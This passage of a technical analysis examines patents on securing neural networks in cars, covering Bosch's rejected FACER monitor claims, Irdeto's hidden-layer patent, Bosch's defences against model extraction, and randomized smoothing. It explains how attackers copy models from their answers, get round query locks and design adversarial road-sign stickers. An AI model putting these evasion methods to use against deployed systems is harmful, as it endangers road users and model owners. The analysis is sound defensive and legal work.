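The dependent claims could have rescued part of the application, because a dependent claim can be new even if claim 1 is not. The examiner rejected them all:

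| Claims | Addition to claim 1 | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 13 | The monitor is an embedded neural network; the protected model is a deep one | FACER |
| 5, 14, 15 | One value per feature map, calculated as a sum | FACER |
| 9, 19 | The attack is a physical intrusion; the monitor runs on the same device | FACER |
| 10, 11 | A program or device that carries out the method | FACER |
| 6, 16, 17 | A corrected output; the fault is a bit error; a countermeasure follows | FACER and the 2018 paper |
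| 7 | Stopping the model or blocking its inputs | FACER and a 2019 patent application on face recognition |
| 8, 18 | Detecting both side-channel attacks and fault injection | FACER and a survey of side-channel attacks |
| 12 | A monitor with recurrent structures | FACER and a 2022 patent application on manipulated inputs |

For the claims in the last four rows, the examiner found no single source with every element and argued obviousness instead. To show obviousness, the examiner must find the missing elements elsewhere in the literature and explain why a specialist would have combined the sources.

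The explanation is strongest for the corrected output. In the 2018 paper, the checking network has an extra output for each class the main network can choose. If the checker reports a critical error, the device uses the checker's most likely class instead of the main network's answer. A specialist who had read FACER would have an obvious reason to add this, because it lets the device recover a correct answer.

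The correction suits a network that puts each image into one class, but it would be of little use to a pedestrian detector, which also has to report positions. Adding up a feature map removes the information about where a pattern appeared, because a response on the left gives the same sum as the same response on the right. FACER uses sums so that ordinary shifts in a camera image do not cause an alarm, but a corrected output calculated from the sums alone could not include the pedestrian's position.

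Under claim 7, the controller stops the model or blocks its inputs after detecting an attack. In the 2019 application, the system discards a face image if the network's intermediate results suggest manipulation. In a moving car, stopping the model or blocking its inputs would work only with a backup function, and blocking the next camera image would not repair damaged weights.

Claim 12 adds recurrent structures, which carry information from one input to the next. The examiner cited the 2022 application for the general point that recurrent networks suit sequential data. A recurrent monitor could help detect the skipped instruction described earlier. Because of sensor noise, two successive camera images are never exactly alike, so an activation vector that repeated exactly would be suspicious. But this benefit would also give a specialist an obvious reason to add recurrence, which makes the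 claim hard to defend.

### Can the monitor detect a side-channel attack?

Under claims 8 and 18, the monitor detects side-channel attacks as well as injected faults. The final rejection contains no explanation of how it would detect side-channel attacks. An antenna near the chip records the electromagnetic field but does not change the numbers inside the chip. For the same images and weights, the feature maps, their sums and the monitor's answer stay the same, so the monitor would raise an alarm equally often with or without the antenna.

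The monitor could at best detect the inputs that an attacker uses. Early attacks on networks fed the chip random pixels, which a checker trained to recognise noise would probably flag. An attacker can avoid this by using real photographs, which also revealed more about the deeper layers in simulations by Qaiss and colleagues. A recurrent monitor might detect thousands of nearly identical images, used for example to search for a neuron's switching point, but a parked car's camera can also produce nearly identical images for hours.

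The alarm would also come late, because the monitor needs the intermediate results, and by then the attacker has already recorded the layers that produced them. Stopping the model could still limit the number of traces the attacker collects.

Another Bosch patent that lists Hettwer as a co-inventor (Guajardo Merchan, Gehrer and colleagues, 2023) is a better starting point for detecting physical interference, because its system takes a baseline measurement of a processor's physical attribute before normal operation. A later measurement could then reveal a hardware change that doesn't affect the network's results, such as the removal of components from the board to get a clearer signal. An antenna held above an unmodified board might still cause no measurable change.

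For claims 8 and 18, the examiner combined FACER with a survey that describes attackers passively measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic field. The excerpts the examiner cited describe these attacks but no way of detecting them from a network's intermediate results. The examiner's reason for combining the two sources, to understand attacks better and so develop countermeasures, is very general. Bosch therefore has a better legal argument on these claims than on the others. But if it relied on them, it would have to show that its description enables a specialist to build a monitor that detects passive measurement.

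### What has happened since

After a final rejection, an applicant can still appeal, or pay for further examination and amend the claims again. Bosch had three months to respond and could extend this to six, until late July 2026. If an applicant does not respond in time, the application lapses.

The final rejection was still the latest event when Prosecution Insights updated its page on 19 April 2026. The application is not among the six US patents that Patent Leaderboard lists as granted to Schorn. The patent office records any later response in Patent Center, its public database.

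Prosecution Insights also gives the application a 78% "grant probability", which is the share of the examiner's 662 completed cases that ended in a patent. The figure is not based on FACER or Bosch's claims.

### Irdeto's patent on watching hidden layers

On 12 May 2026, the US patent office granted Irdeto, a Dutch security company, patent 12,625,951 for a method that also monitors a network's intermediate results. The method, described in *System and method for preventing attacks on a machine learning model* (Hickie, 2026), is meant to detect manipulated inputs that look normal at the level of pixels. A program that checks only pixel brightness would miss a face with three eyes, because it cannot identify eyes. The hidden layers of a face recognition network already respond to such features, so a monitor can use their results instead of learning the features again.

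To infringe claim 1, a method has to include all of these steps:

1. A trained model receives input data.
2. The method retrieves the activation values of neurons in the hidden layers.
3. A classifier uses those values to sort the input data into normal and anomalous data.
4. The method determines whether the input contains anomalous data and takes protective action accordingly.

Two other independent claims cover a computer system and a storage medium with the same steps. In the dependent claims, the protective action can be stopping the model, giving a predefined answer or notifying somebody.

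Irdeto's claim is broader than Bosch's in one respect, because it allows any classifier and requires neither sums nor a smaller neural network. But the classifier has to assess the input data, and a fault inside the chip leaves that data unchanged. The claim therefore does not appear to cover a monitor that looks only for hardware faults, though it may well cover one that looks for manipulated road signs.

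A competitor could also use FACER to challenge Irdeto's patent, because the paper appeared more than two years before the patent's priority date of 10 March 2023. FACER retrieves the outputs of hidden layers, uses a classifier to separate normal images from anomalous ones, and recommends activating safety measures when input noise is excessive. Irdeto could reply that the paper tested distorted images and unfamiliar objects, not attacks. But the paper lists manipulated inputs among the anomalies that threaten a network, so a competitor would have a serious argument that the claim is not new or is at least obvious. In the United States, anyone other than the owner can ask the patent office to review a granted patent on the basis of earlier publications.

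## Bosch's patents against copying a model through its answers

An attacker can copy a model without disturbing or measuring the chip. They send the model many inputs, record its answers and train their own network on the pairs. The chip works normally throughout, so a monitor that looks for hardware faults has nothing to detect. Since 2019, Bosch has filed more than a dozen patent applications against this form of model extraction. Most describe methods meant to recognise the attacker's inputs, and some of these methods then lock the attacker out.

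### Training a substitute

Bosch's US application 2023/0050484, *Method of Training a Module and Method of Preventing Capture* (2023), describes how an attacker usually trains a copy, which researchers call a substitute, from a model's answers. The attacker starts with random inputs of the right size. Once they know more about the model, they switch to data from its field, such as street scenes for a pedestrian detector, and get a better copy with less effort.

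Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, add that attackers use earlier answers to choose the next queries. If the substitute can't distinguish cyclists from motorcyclists in certain images, it learns more from the original's answers to those images than from answers to easy ones. The survey lists models for object detection and path planning in automated driving among those that outsiders can reconstruct this way.

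The substitute doesn't need the original's architecture, and its weights will be different.

### Bosch's copied pedestrian detector

In marketing slides for AIShield, its security product for AI models, Bosch (2021) reported copying a pedestrian detector meant for automated driving. The original had taken months, large private datasets and about 2 million euros to develop. Copying it took less than two hours, and the copy's accuracy was within 4% of the original's.

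The slides do not give the number of queries, the architecture or the hardware, so nobody could repeat the experiment from them. According to a footnote, the 2 million euros is an estimate based on two websites' price guides for AI projects. Bosch's *AIShield* (2022) repeats the figure as the "investment", without the footnote. The copy may also make different mistakes from the original, even if its accuracy is similar.

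In two hours of ordinary driving, the pedestrian detector described earlier would give an attacker 72,000 answers.

Sample reports from AIShield do give query counts. In AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024) of a text classifier, 20,000 queries produced a copy that classified 73% of 1,400 test samples correctly, compared with 96% for the original. AIShield rated the risk as critical. It gave the same rating in a *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024) of a forecasting model, after 50,000 queries. In a third *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), of a network that divides images into regions, AIShield rated the risk as low, but it sent only 500 queries, and a patient attacker would send more.

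Like the networks that control machines, forecasting models turn a series of measurements into numbers. The controller for Beckhoff's levitating carrier produces 50,000 outputs in 12.5 seconds.

### The applications from 2019 to 2026

Bosch filed its first two applications, both titled *A Method to Prevent Capturing of Models* (2022), in India in June 2019, four days apart. In the earlier one, the system answers "don't know" if an input belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. In the later one, the system checks whether an input is "right" or "wrong". It calculates how much information the user has gained from wrong inputs and locks itself when the total passes a threshold.

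US 2023/0050484 adds a trained module that flags suspicious inputs and the users who sent them. An Indian filing of August 2020, *A Method of Training a Submodule and Preventing Capture* (2023), introduces a submodule that examines the input and a "subset" derived from it, and a blocker that inputs pass through before reaching the model. In a January 2021 filing with the same title (2023), the submodule runs a second model, with different parameters, beside the first.

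The table lists the main applications by the filing date of the document shown. Several are based on Indian filings made up to a year earlier. Most of the US entries come from IPqwery's *Robert Bosch Engineering and Business Solutions Private Limited*, which lists patents and applications that Bosch shares with its Indian software company.

| Filed | Document | Idea | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | EP 4007978 | Answer "don't know" to unfamiliar inputs | Application |
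| May 2020 | EP 4007979 | Lock the system at an information threshold | Application |
| December 2020 | US 2023/0050484 | Flag inputs and users, then lock | Pending in 2025 |
| July 2021 | US 18/005,924 | Examine the input and an altered version of it | Pending in 2025 |
| September 2021 | US 18/040,536 | The same, with a transposed version | Final rejection |
| September 2021 | US 12,212,682 | Verify signatures before answering | Granted January 2025 |
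| October 2021 | US 12,032,688 | Manipulate the answers to suspected attacks | Granted July 2024 |
| December 2021 | EP 4278305 | Run a second model beside the first | Application |
| October 2022 | US 18/704,134 | Look for non-robust features | Pending in 2025 |
| June 2024 | EP 4736047 | Copy one's own model as a test | Application, published May 2026 |

IPqwery lists none of these applications as abandoned, but it uses only the labels "pending" and "in force". It also applies "in force" to international applications, so the label does not prove that an office has granted a patent. Neither of the two granted US patents mentions information gain in its abstract.

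Bosch's 2022 advertising slides, by contrast, credit AIShield with more than 20 patents in AI security, and AIShield later claimed over 45. *Bosch Aishield To Protect AI Systems and Bolster Digital Trust*, which Parmar and Phadke wrote after the product's launch in January 2022, calls it "patented". Manoj Parmar directed the AIShield programme and is an inventor on most of the applications. The first US patent in the table came two and a half years after the launch, so these figures probably include applications, unless Bosch was counting patents from other countries.

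### A rejection for obviousness

Prosecution Insights' *A Method of Training a Submodule and Preventing Capture* reproduces the final rejection of application 18/040,536. In the application's method, the submodule transposes the input, which for an image would normally mean swapping its rows and columns. It can then run two models on both versions and compare the answers. The models should give similar answers for a clear photograph, but may not for random noise.

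The examiner found no single source that described the whole method, but said a specialist would have found it obvious to combine three earlier patent applications. One describes running data through a trained model, another describes using a firewall to protect small connected devices, and the third describes preparing records of network traffic for analysis.

This rejection is less convincing than the one based on the FACER paper. The passages cited from the second and third applications concern attacks on computer networks, not attempts to copy a model. The examiner also treated encoding and compressing data as forms of transposing it. Bosch objected that the third application transforms its data rather than extracting a subset, but the examiner replied that grouping traffic into separate flows creates subsets.

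The examiner also objected that the claims overlap too much with Bosch's own application 18/005,924. Bosch can resolve this objection by filing a terminal disclaimer, a declaration that prevents the second patent from outlasting the first, but the rejection for obviousness would remain.

### What US 2023/0050484 describes

The application has two independent claims. Under claim 1, a developer trains the module that will recognise attacks:

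1. The module receives inputs and labels them as good or bad. Good inputs are those that have led to expected outputs in the past, and bad ones led to unexpected outputs.
2. It sorts the inputs into these two classes. A dependent claim adds that the bad inputs must not outnumber the good ones.
3. The sorted inputs go to the model that needs protection, and the module records how the model behaves.

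Claim 5 covers the finished system:

1. A user sends an input, which goes to both the model and the trained module.
2. The module flags the input and the user.
3. A further module calculates the information gain, meaning how much the user has learned from the answers.
4. A blocker locks the user out on the basis of that figure.

Further claims add a threshold for each user and a cumulative one for all users. If many attackers each send a few queries, the whole system locks once their combined queries exceed the cumulative threshold. Bosch suggests the system could unlock after a fixed time, after a certain number of "right" inputs, or by manual override.

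The application includes no experiments, so Bosch does not report how many attacks the module detected or how often it flagged a genuine user. Bosch also suggests no value for either threshold and gives no formula for information gain. In a dependent claim, it adds only that the system computes information gain "using information gain methodology".

This omission could cause trouble during examination. Sterne Kessler's *Disclosing the undisclosable* (2026) explains that a US patent can describe well-known techniques briefly but must disclose how a novel calculation works. In 2024, the patent office's appeal board upheld the rejection of a method for detecting anomalies because the description lacked critical details of how to carry it out.

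Bosch could reply that information gain is a standard measure known to every specialist. This argument would help with disclosure but make the feature easier to dismiss as obvious. In rejecting application 18/040,536, the examiner read "information gain module" so broadly that an earlier application's thresholds and scores matched it.

### What a threshold would allow

Information theory offers a natural definition. If an answer can take several values with probabilities p, its uncertainty in bits is

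H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

The information gain is the uncertainty before the answer minus the uncertainty afterwards. With ten equally likely classes, a label removes log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of uncertainty, which is the most a label from ten classes can remove on average.

| Threshold | Labels before the lock | Time at ten images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 301 | 30 seconds |
| 10,000 bits | 3,010 | 5 minutes |
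| 66,000 bits | About 19,900 | 33 minutes |

If AIShield's text classifier had ten classes, its 20,000 answers carried at most about 66,000 bits, so a threshold at that level would have been reached too late to prevent the copy.

The true gain is smaller, because it depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose the substitute predicts the original's label correctly 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other nine classes. The next answer then carries only 0.79 bits on average. The controller can't calculate this figure because it has no access to the substitute, so it must either use the maximum or estimate what an average attacker would know.

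The maximum also depends on the type of output. A detector returns boxes, each with four coordinates, a class and a confidence score. With 640 possible values per coordinate, eight classes and 256 confidence levels, one box can carry up to about 48 bits. An image with five boxes could exceed 240 bits, so a 1,000-bit threshold would lock the detector on the fifth such image.

More bits don't necessarily mean a better copy. A network that assigns each pixel of a 100-by-100 image to one of two classes gives up to 10,000 bits per answer, or 5 million bits in 500 answers. That is about 75 times the maximum for the text classifier, yet AIShield rated the 500-query test as low risk. Most pixels belong to the same class as their neighbours, so the answers contain much less information than the maximum.

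A copy also doesn't have to contain as much information as the original's weights. The pedestrian detector's 11.2 million 8-bit weights take up about 90 million bits. If they were completely unpredictable, an attacker would need at least 27 million ten-class labels to determine them all. A useful substitute requires far fewer labels, because the attacker can start from a public network that already recognises edges, wheels and people. A manufacturer would therefore have to find the right threshold by attacking its own model.

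### Who is the user of a camera?

For a model on a server, where each user has an account, Bosch suggests storing a profile of each suspicious user, with the time of the attack, physical and digital location, demographic information and number of bad inputs. The system can then lock out a first-time attacker temporarily and treat a habitual one more strictly.

A pedestrian detector in a car receives camera images that come with no user name or password, so the controller has no clear user to lock out. Locking out the camera would switch off the detector, and locking out the driver would penalize them for whatever is in front of the car. An attacker with the hardware on a workbench can put a screen in front of the camera or feed images into its cable, and the controller still registers the same source.

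The granted patent US 12,212,682 may help against attackers who feed in images through the camera cable. According to its abstract, the system includes a signature verification module, a hash module and a key generation module. A carmaker could apply the general idea by having the camera sign every image, so that the controller rejects images from other devices. An attacker could still show images on a screen in front of the lens, because the real camera would sign whatever it recorded.

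Someone who owns the device can also get around the count by waiting for a timed lock to end or by sending ordinary images until the controller has seen enough "right" ones. If the controller keeps the count only in working memory, switching off the power clears it. The owner can also split 20,000 queries among ten controllers from a scrapyard, so that each answers only 2,000. A cumulative threshold can be applied to the total only if the controllers report to a common server.

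The method fits interfaces where a person logs in. A factory's inspection system might let technicians upload test images, and a vehicle controller might accept them through a workshop tool. In both cases the system could identify an account and lock it without stopping normal operation. But a technician locked out of the upload function could still record the inspection camera's images and the system's decisions.

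AIShield's architecture also suits servers better than cars. The 2022 slides show a second model that monitors incoming requests in a cloud system and sends a control signal when it detects an attack. Bosch offers the product for edge devices as well, and the list of attackers in its diagram includes one who "possesses client device", but the stolen device only sends requests to a server, where the protected model runs. By 2026, the menu on AIShield's *Press Releases* page also included an "ML Firewall" and safeguards for generative AI.

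### Locks and false answers in a moving car

Locking a safety function has the same drawback as the run limit that Kiri and colleagues proposed, because the car could lose its pedestrian detector during a journey.

Ordinary driving could trigger the lock. As calculated earlier, an error rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour. Each adds 3.3 bits to the count, so the controller would reach a 1,000-bit threshold after 50 minutes and a 66,000-bit threshold after 55 hours, unless it regularly reset the count. Even with the higher threshold, someone who drives an hour a day would lose the detector after about eight weeks.

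Bosch's description makes this problem worse. Bosch assumes that attack inputs greatly outnumber normal ones in real use as well as in training, and balances the two groups so that the module does not classify every input as an attack. In a car, where attacks are rare, such a module would greatly overestimate how likely they are, and the developer would have to correct for this.

An attacker can also trigger the lock deliberately. A pattern on a lorry or roadside screen that the module misclassifies as an attack would use up 1,000 bits after only about 30 seconds in view. A higher threshold makes this harder but lets someone copying the model collect more answers.

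In a car, manipulated answers would be more dangerous than a lock. Under US 12,032,688, when the blocker detects an attack, it changes the output and notifies the owner. Another Bosch application, 18/692,145, uses "class swapping" to generate the output for invalid inputs. On a server, a wrong label spoils the attacker's training data and does little harm to anyone else. If a car wrongly suspected an attack and swapped "pedestrian" for another class, the braking software would receive the wrong label for a real person.

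The first idea from 2019 is safer. A detector that reports "don't know" lets the braking software treat the unfamiliar object as an obstacle or hand over to a backup function. The attacker also learns from that answer that the input lies outside the known classes, but the car doesn't have to lock itself or output a made-up result.

### Queries that look like normal driving

Several of Bosch's later applications describe methods meant to recognise artificial images by their statistical properties. The method in application 18/704,134 looks for non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network classify an image but that a tiny change can destroy. These features include fine textures that people barely notice, and they may differ between an artificially generated image and a photograph.

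Application 18/841,215, filed in February 2023, describes a method that measures how much coarse and fine detail an image contains and compares the result with stored reference patterns. Photographs consist mostly of large areas that change gradually, whereas in random noise each pixel is unrelated to the next. A controller could make this comparison without running a second neural network. The methods that compare two models on two versions of each image could need up to four model runs per image, too many for a detector that already uses most of its 100 milliseconds per image.

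These checks could stop the random queries that many attacks begin with, but they would not stop an attacker who shows a car's camera the kind of public driving images that Karjol and Hanna used for training. These images are real photographs, so they would have the expected textures and level of detail.

Instead of choosing images, the attacker can drive the car and record what the camera sees together with the detector's answers. Successive images are nearly identical, so the attacker might keep only one a second, and collecting 20,000 would then take about five and a half hours. The controller receives the inputs it was built for, so no input classifier can distinguish this from normal use. The researchers who copied Beckhoff's controller used a similar approach.

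Such a recording requires access to the answers. If the list of boxes never leaves the chip and the attacker sees only whether the car brakes, the attacker learns at most one bit from each image, and usually much less because the car seldom brakes for a pedestrian. Zhao and colleagues list restricting access, making outputs less exact and monitoring queries among the defences for online services, and point out that protection can reduce the quality of the service. In a car, the braking software still needs the exact boxes, so the manufacturer would have to encrypt them on the way or keep the detector and the braking decision on the same chip.

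### Copying one's own model as a test

Bosch's European application 4736047 avoids the problem of distinguishing attackers from drivers, because the manufacturer uses it before the model goes on sale. Mankodiya, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *A Method of Assessing Vulnerability of an AI Model*, describe how to build a "stolen" copy and improve it step by step:

1. Send a prepared set of attack inputs to the original and train a first copy on the answers.
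2. Take a test image and calculate which parts of it most influenced the copy's answer. The result is a saliency map.
3. Change the parts that the copy considers unimportant.
4. Send the changed image to the original and train the copy on the new answer.
5. Repeat with other images, then analyse how the final copy responds to random inputs.

Suppose the copy recognises a pedestrian by the legs and ignores the background. The tester changes the background and queries the original again. If the answer changes, the original must have been using the background, and the copy learns this. If it doesn't, the copy was probably using the right parts of the image.

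The application's claims include no results, but the method needs no extra computing time on the controller and cannot lock a car. It would also estimate how many answers a useful copy requires, which US 2023/0050484 does not. A related application, 18/693,912, describes a statistical search for the queries most likely to defeat an existing defence.

This kind of test shows how well one method of attack worked. A competitor with better training images or more time could make a better copy, so a poor copy in the laboratory doesn't prove that the model is safe. A thief could also follow the test procedure to copy a model, because the steps are the same.

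### Calculating the weights from the answers

A cryptanalytic attack treats the network as a system of equations and uses its inputs and outputs to solve for the weights. According to NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, such attacks took between 14 minutes and 4 hours to extract the unprotected test networks.

Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University presented a defence at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. They had noticed that these attacks depend on differences between the neurons in a layer. An attacker collects inputs at which neurons switch on or off and has to work out which neuron each input belongs to. This is easy if one neuron has the weights 2 and 4 and another has 3 and 1, because they respond to their two input values in clearly different proportions. It is much harder if one has the weights 2.5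 and 2.5 and the other has 2.4 and 2.6.

Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Kurian and Aysu add a penalty for differences between neurons. In simplified form, the new loss is

L = L(errors) + λ × Σ ‖w(i) − w(j)‖²,

where w(i) and w(j) are the weights of two neurons in the same layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the first pair above, the squared distance is (2 − 3)² + (4 − 1)² = 10. For the second it is 0.02. The developer can apply the penalty to one layer or several, and to all or some of their neurons.

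Retraining changed accuracy by less than 1% and sometimes improved it. After retraining, attacks that ran for days failed to extract the networks. Kurian and Aysu also developed a way to estimate an attack's chance of success without running it for days. Aysu expects people to find a way around the defence eventually.

The method suits a controller because it adds work only during training. The finished network needs no extra memory or computing time, so even the levitating carrier's controller would meet its deadline. A carmaker could retrain its pedestrian detector this way and deliver it with the next update.

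NC State's defence does not prevent anyone from training a substitute on the protected network's answers, which are still accurate. Cryptanalytic extraction is also a less pressing threat than substitute training for most vehicle hardware, since earlier attacks generally needed very precise scores and a controller calculates with 8-bit integers. Making neurons similar might hinder the attack by Coqueret and colleagues, which finds switching points by measuring the chip, but NC State's announcement describes tests only against attacks that use inputs and outputs. It also gives no results for 8-bit networks, where rounding could make two similar neurons identical and the controller would then spend time calculating the same result twice.

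## Manipulated inputs and the Bosch and Carnegie Mellon patent on randomized smoothing

An attacker can use a copied pedestrian detector to design adversarial examples. These are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer, although a person would still recognise what they show. Some alterations are faint patterns across the whole image, while others are conspicuous but small, such as stickers on a road sign.

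### How a small change misleads a network

A network sums many products, so tiny changes to the input can add up to a large effect. Suppose a simplified classifier multiplies 1,000 pixels by weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and reports a stop sign if the total is positive. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by two of the 255 brightness levels and brightens the others by two. The total falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 20. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.6.

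With a real network, the attacker calculates for each pixel whether brightening it makes the right answer more or less likely, then brightens or darkens it to make that answer less likely. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust altered a satellite image this way in a single step, and the network no longer marked the ship correctly.

This calculation requires the weights. Without them, the attacker designs the pattern on a publicly available network and hopes that it also works on the target. A pattern on a real sign must work from different distances and angles, so attackers mostly use visible stickers or posters that cover the whole sign.

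### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, with printed speed limit signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving. This study and later ones each tested only one car model.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a car. For each attack, they used two public detectors to design stickers, which they put on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They tried each of the resulting 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car three times.

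| Car | Sign | Combinations | Successful | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were on car 2, which did not show the stop sign in any of the six runs with those two stickers. In the original papers, the same attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average against networks unfamiliar to the attackers.

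Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs is one reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign in only 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). Memory helps an attack that uses a fake sign, because the sign has to fool the car only once. An attack that works 20% of the time at each of the ten moments succeeds at least once in 89% of cases.

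Memory can't be the whole explanation, because car 1 did not retain signs and still resisted every attack, while car 2 did and was the only one fooled. The test conditions also favoured the cars. They approached the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which gave them about 22 seconds to recognise it, compared with less than four at 50 km/h.

An attacker who has extracted the car's own network no longer needs a pattern that transfers from a public network. The car's memory still helps protect it in this case. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rate of some earlier hiding attacks dropped to 6.6% or less, even though the attackers had complete knowledge of the network.

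### How randomized smoothing works

Developers often defend a network with adversarial training, adding manipulated images to the training data. This adds no computing time in the car, but it doesn't prove that a new attack will fail. Cohen, Schmidt and Kolter (2025), in *Device and method to improve the robustness against 'adversarial examples'*, describe a way to calculate how large a change to the input the network's answer is guaranteed to withstand. The US patent office granted Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University this patent, number 12,254,384, on 18 March 2025.

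The calculation builds on randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one:

1. Make many copies of the input image and add different random noise to each. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve.
2. Run the original network on every copy and count how often it returns each class.
3. Return the most frequent class, or no answer if the vote is too close.
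4. Calculate from the counts a radius R. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The network returns the most likely class for a noisy copy with probability pA and the second most likely class with probability pB. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 90% of the curve lies below about 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

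The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64.

On the usual scale of 255 levels, an attacker could change one pixel value by up to 163 levels, or 100 values by up to 16 levels each, without altering the answer.

The guarantee works because the noise largely masks a small change. Noisy copies of the manipulated image follow the same bell curve as those of the original, shifted slightly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculated the most that this shift could lower pA for any network. With the numbers above, a change of size 0.3 can lower pA from 90% to 75% at worst, so the right class still wins the vote. A change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. They also proved that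 these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The proof assumes nothing about the original network. It can therefore be an 8-bit network on an accelerator that the device maker can't inspect.

### The claims and the 2019 paper

Jeremy Cohen and Zico Kolter worked on both the paper and the patent. Kolter was at Carnegie Mellon and the Bosch Center for AI, and a Bosch grant supported Cohen. Bosch filed the first application in Europe on 4 February 2019, apparently just before the paper appeared that month. For Bosch's monitoring network FACER, the paper came before the patent application.

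The European Patent Office granted its version of the patent in October 2022. Its record of *Device and Method to Improve the Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2022) lists two documents cited in examination, a Wikipedia article on statistics and a thesis on website clicks, but not the researchers' own paper.

The US application, which Cohen, Schmidt and Kolter (2021) published under the same title as the patent, shows the claims before the US examination ended:

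| Published claims | Content | In the 2019 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 18 | Find pA and pB for a sensor signal and calculate a robustness value from them | Yes, for any input |
| 19–22 | Guess the top class first, use cautious estimates, set pB to 1 − pA | Yes |
| 24, 26 | Take the smallest value in a test set and continue training if the classifier is not robust | No |
| 27 | Send doubtful images to a server, get the right class back and retrain | No |
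| 28, 29 | Adjust the sensor, for example by zooming in | No |
| 30, 31 | Switch a vehicle, machine or door lock to a safe mode | No |

Two 2018 papers cited in the application had already described randomized smoothing, with smaller guaranteed radii. The new part of claim 17 is the formula, and the abstract of the granted patent still describes the same steps. If the granted claim kept that wording, a competitor could avoid infringing it by taking the majority vote without calculating a robustness value.

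The test in claims 24 and 26 would be hard to pass. The application suggests recording a robustness value of −1 when the vote gives no clear winner, so a single such image in a test set of thousands would make the smallest value −1, and training would never end. The description also suggests using the median or average instead, which would avoid this problem but could hide a group of images on which the classifier is weak.

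### Results from 2019 to 2026

Researchers measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, the original smoothed classifiers reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reached 74%. The figures in brackets show accuracy on unaltered images:

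| Radius | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

An ordinary network classifies noisy images poorly, so Cohen's group trained theirs on noisy images, which reduced its accuracy on clean ones. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead use a second network to remove most of the noise before classification, and train the classifier on the cases where this removal works worst. The second network has 552 million parameters, about 49 times as many as the pedestrian detector, and would have to run on every noisy copy. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested only 100 ImageNet images, so a single image shifts the result by a full percentage point.

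*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that randomized smoothing can still certify models only against small attacks and still lowers their accuracy on normal inputs.

Lipschitz networks provide a guarantee without noise because their designers limit how much a change in the input can change the output. If the output can change by at most K times the change in the input, and a two-class network's score is 0.6 away from the decision threshold, no input change smaller than 0.6/K can alter the answer. The limits of the layers multiply, so ten layers that could each double a change give K = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The guarantee then covers only changes smaller than about 0.0006, which is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build layers that cannot enlarge a change.

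*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to between 1 and 2 billion parameters. At a radius of 1, it improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points over earlier ones.

### What it costs on a controller

Suppose one run of the network takes 10 milliseconds and the controller performs the noisy runs one after another. The last column shows the largest radius it could certify with 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, even if every noisy copy received the same class:

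| Noisy runs | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 1.4 metres | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 1 second | 14 metres | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 139 metres | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 1.4 kilometres | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 13.9 kilometres | 1.91 |

Only ten runs fit into the 100 milliseconds that *FALCON* allows per image. Ten matching answers are too few to conclude with 99.9% confidence that pA is much above one half, so the guarantee is practically useless. The controller would also need about 1.2 million random numbers for each noisy copy of a 640-by-640 colour image.

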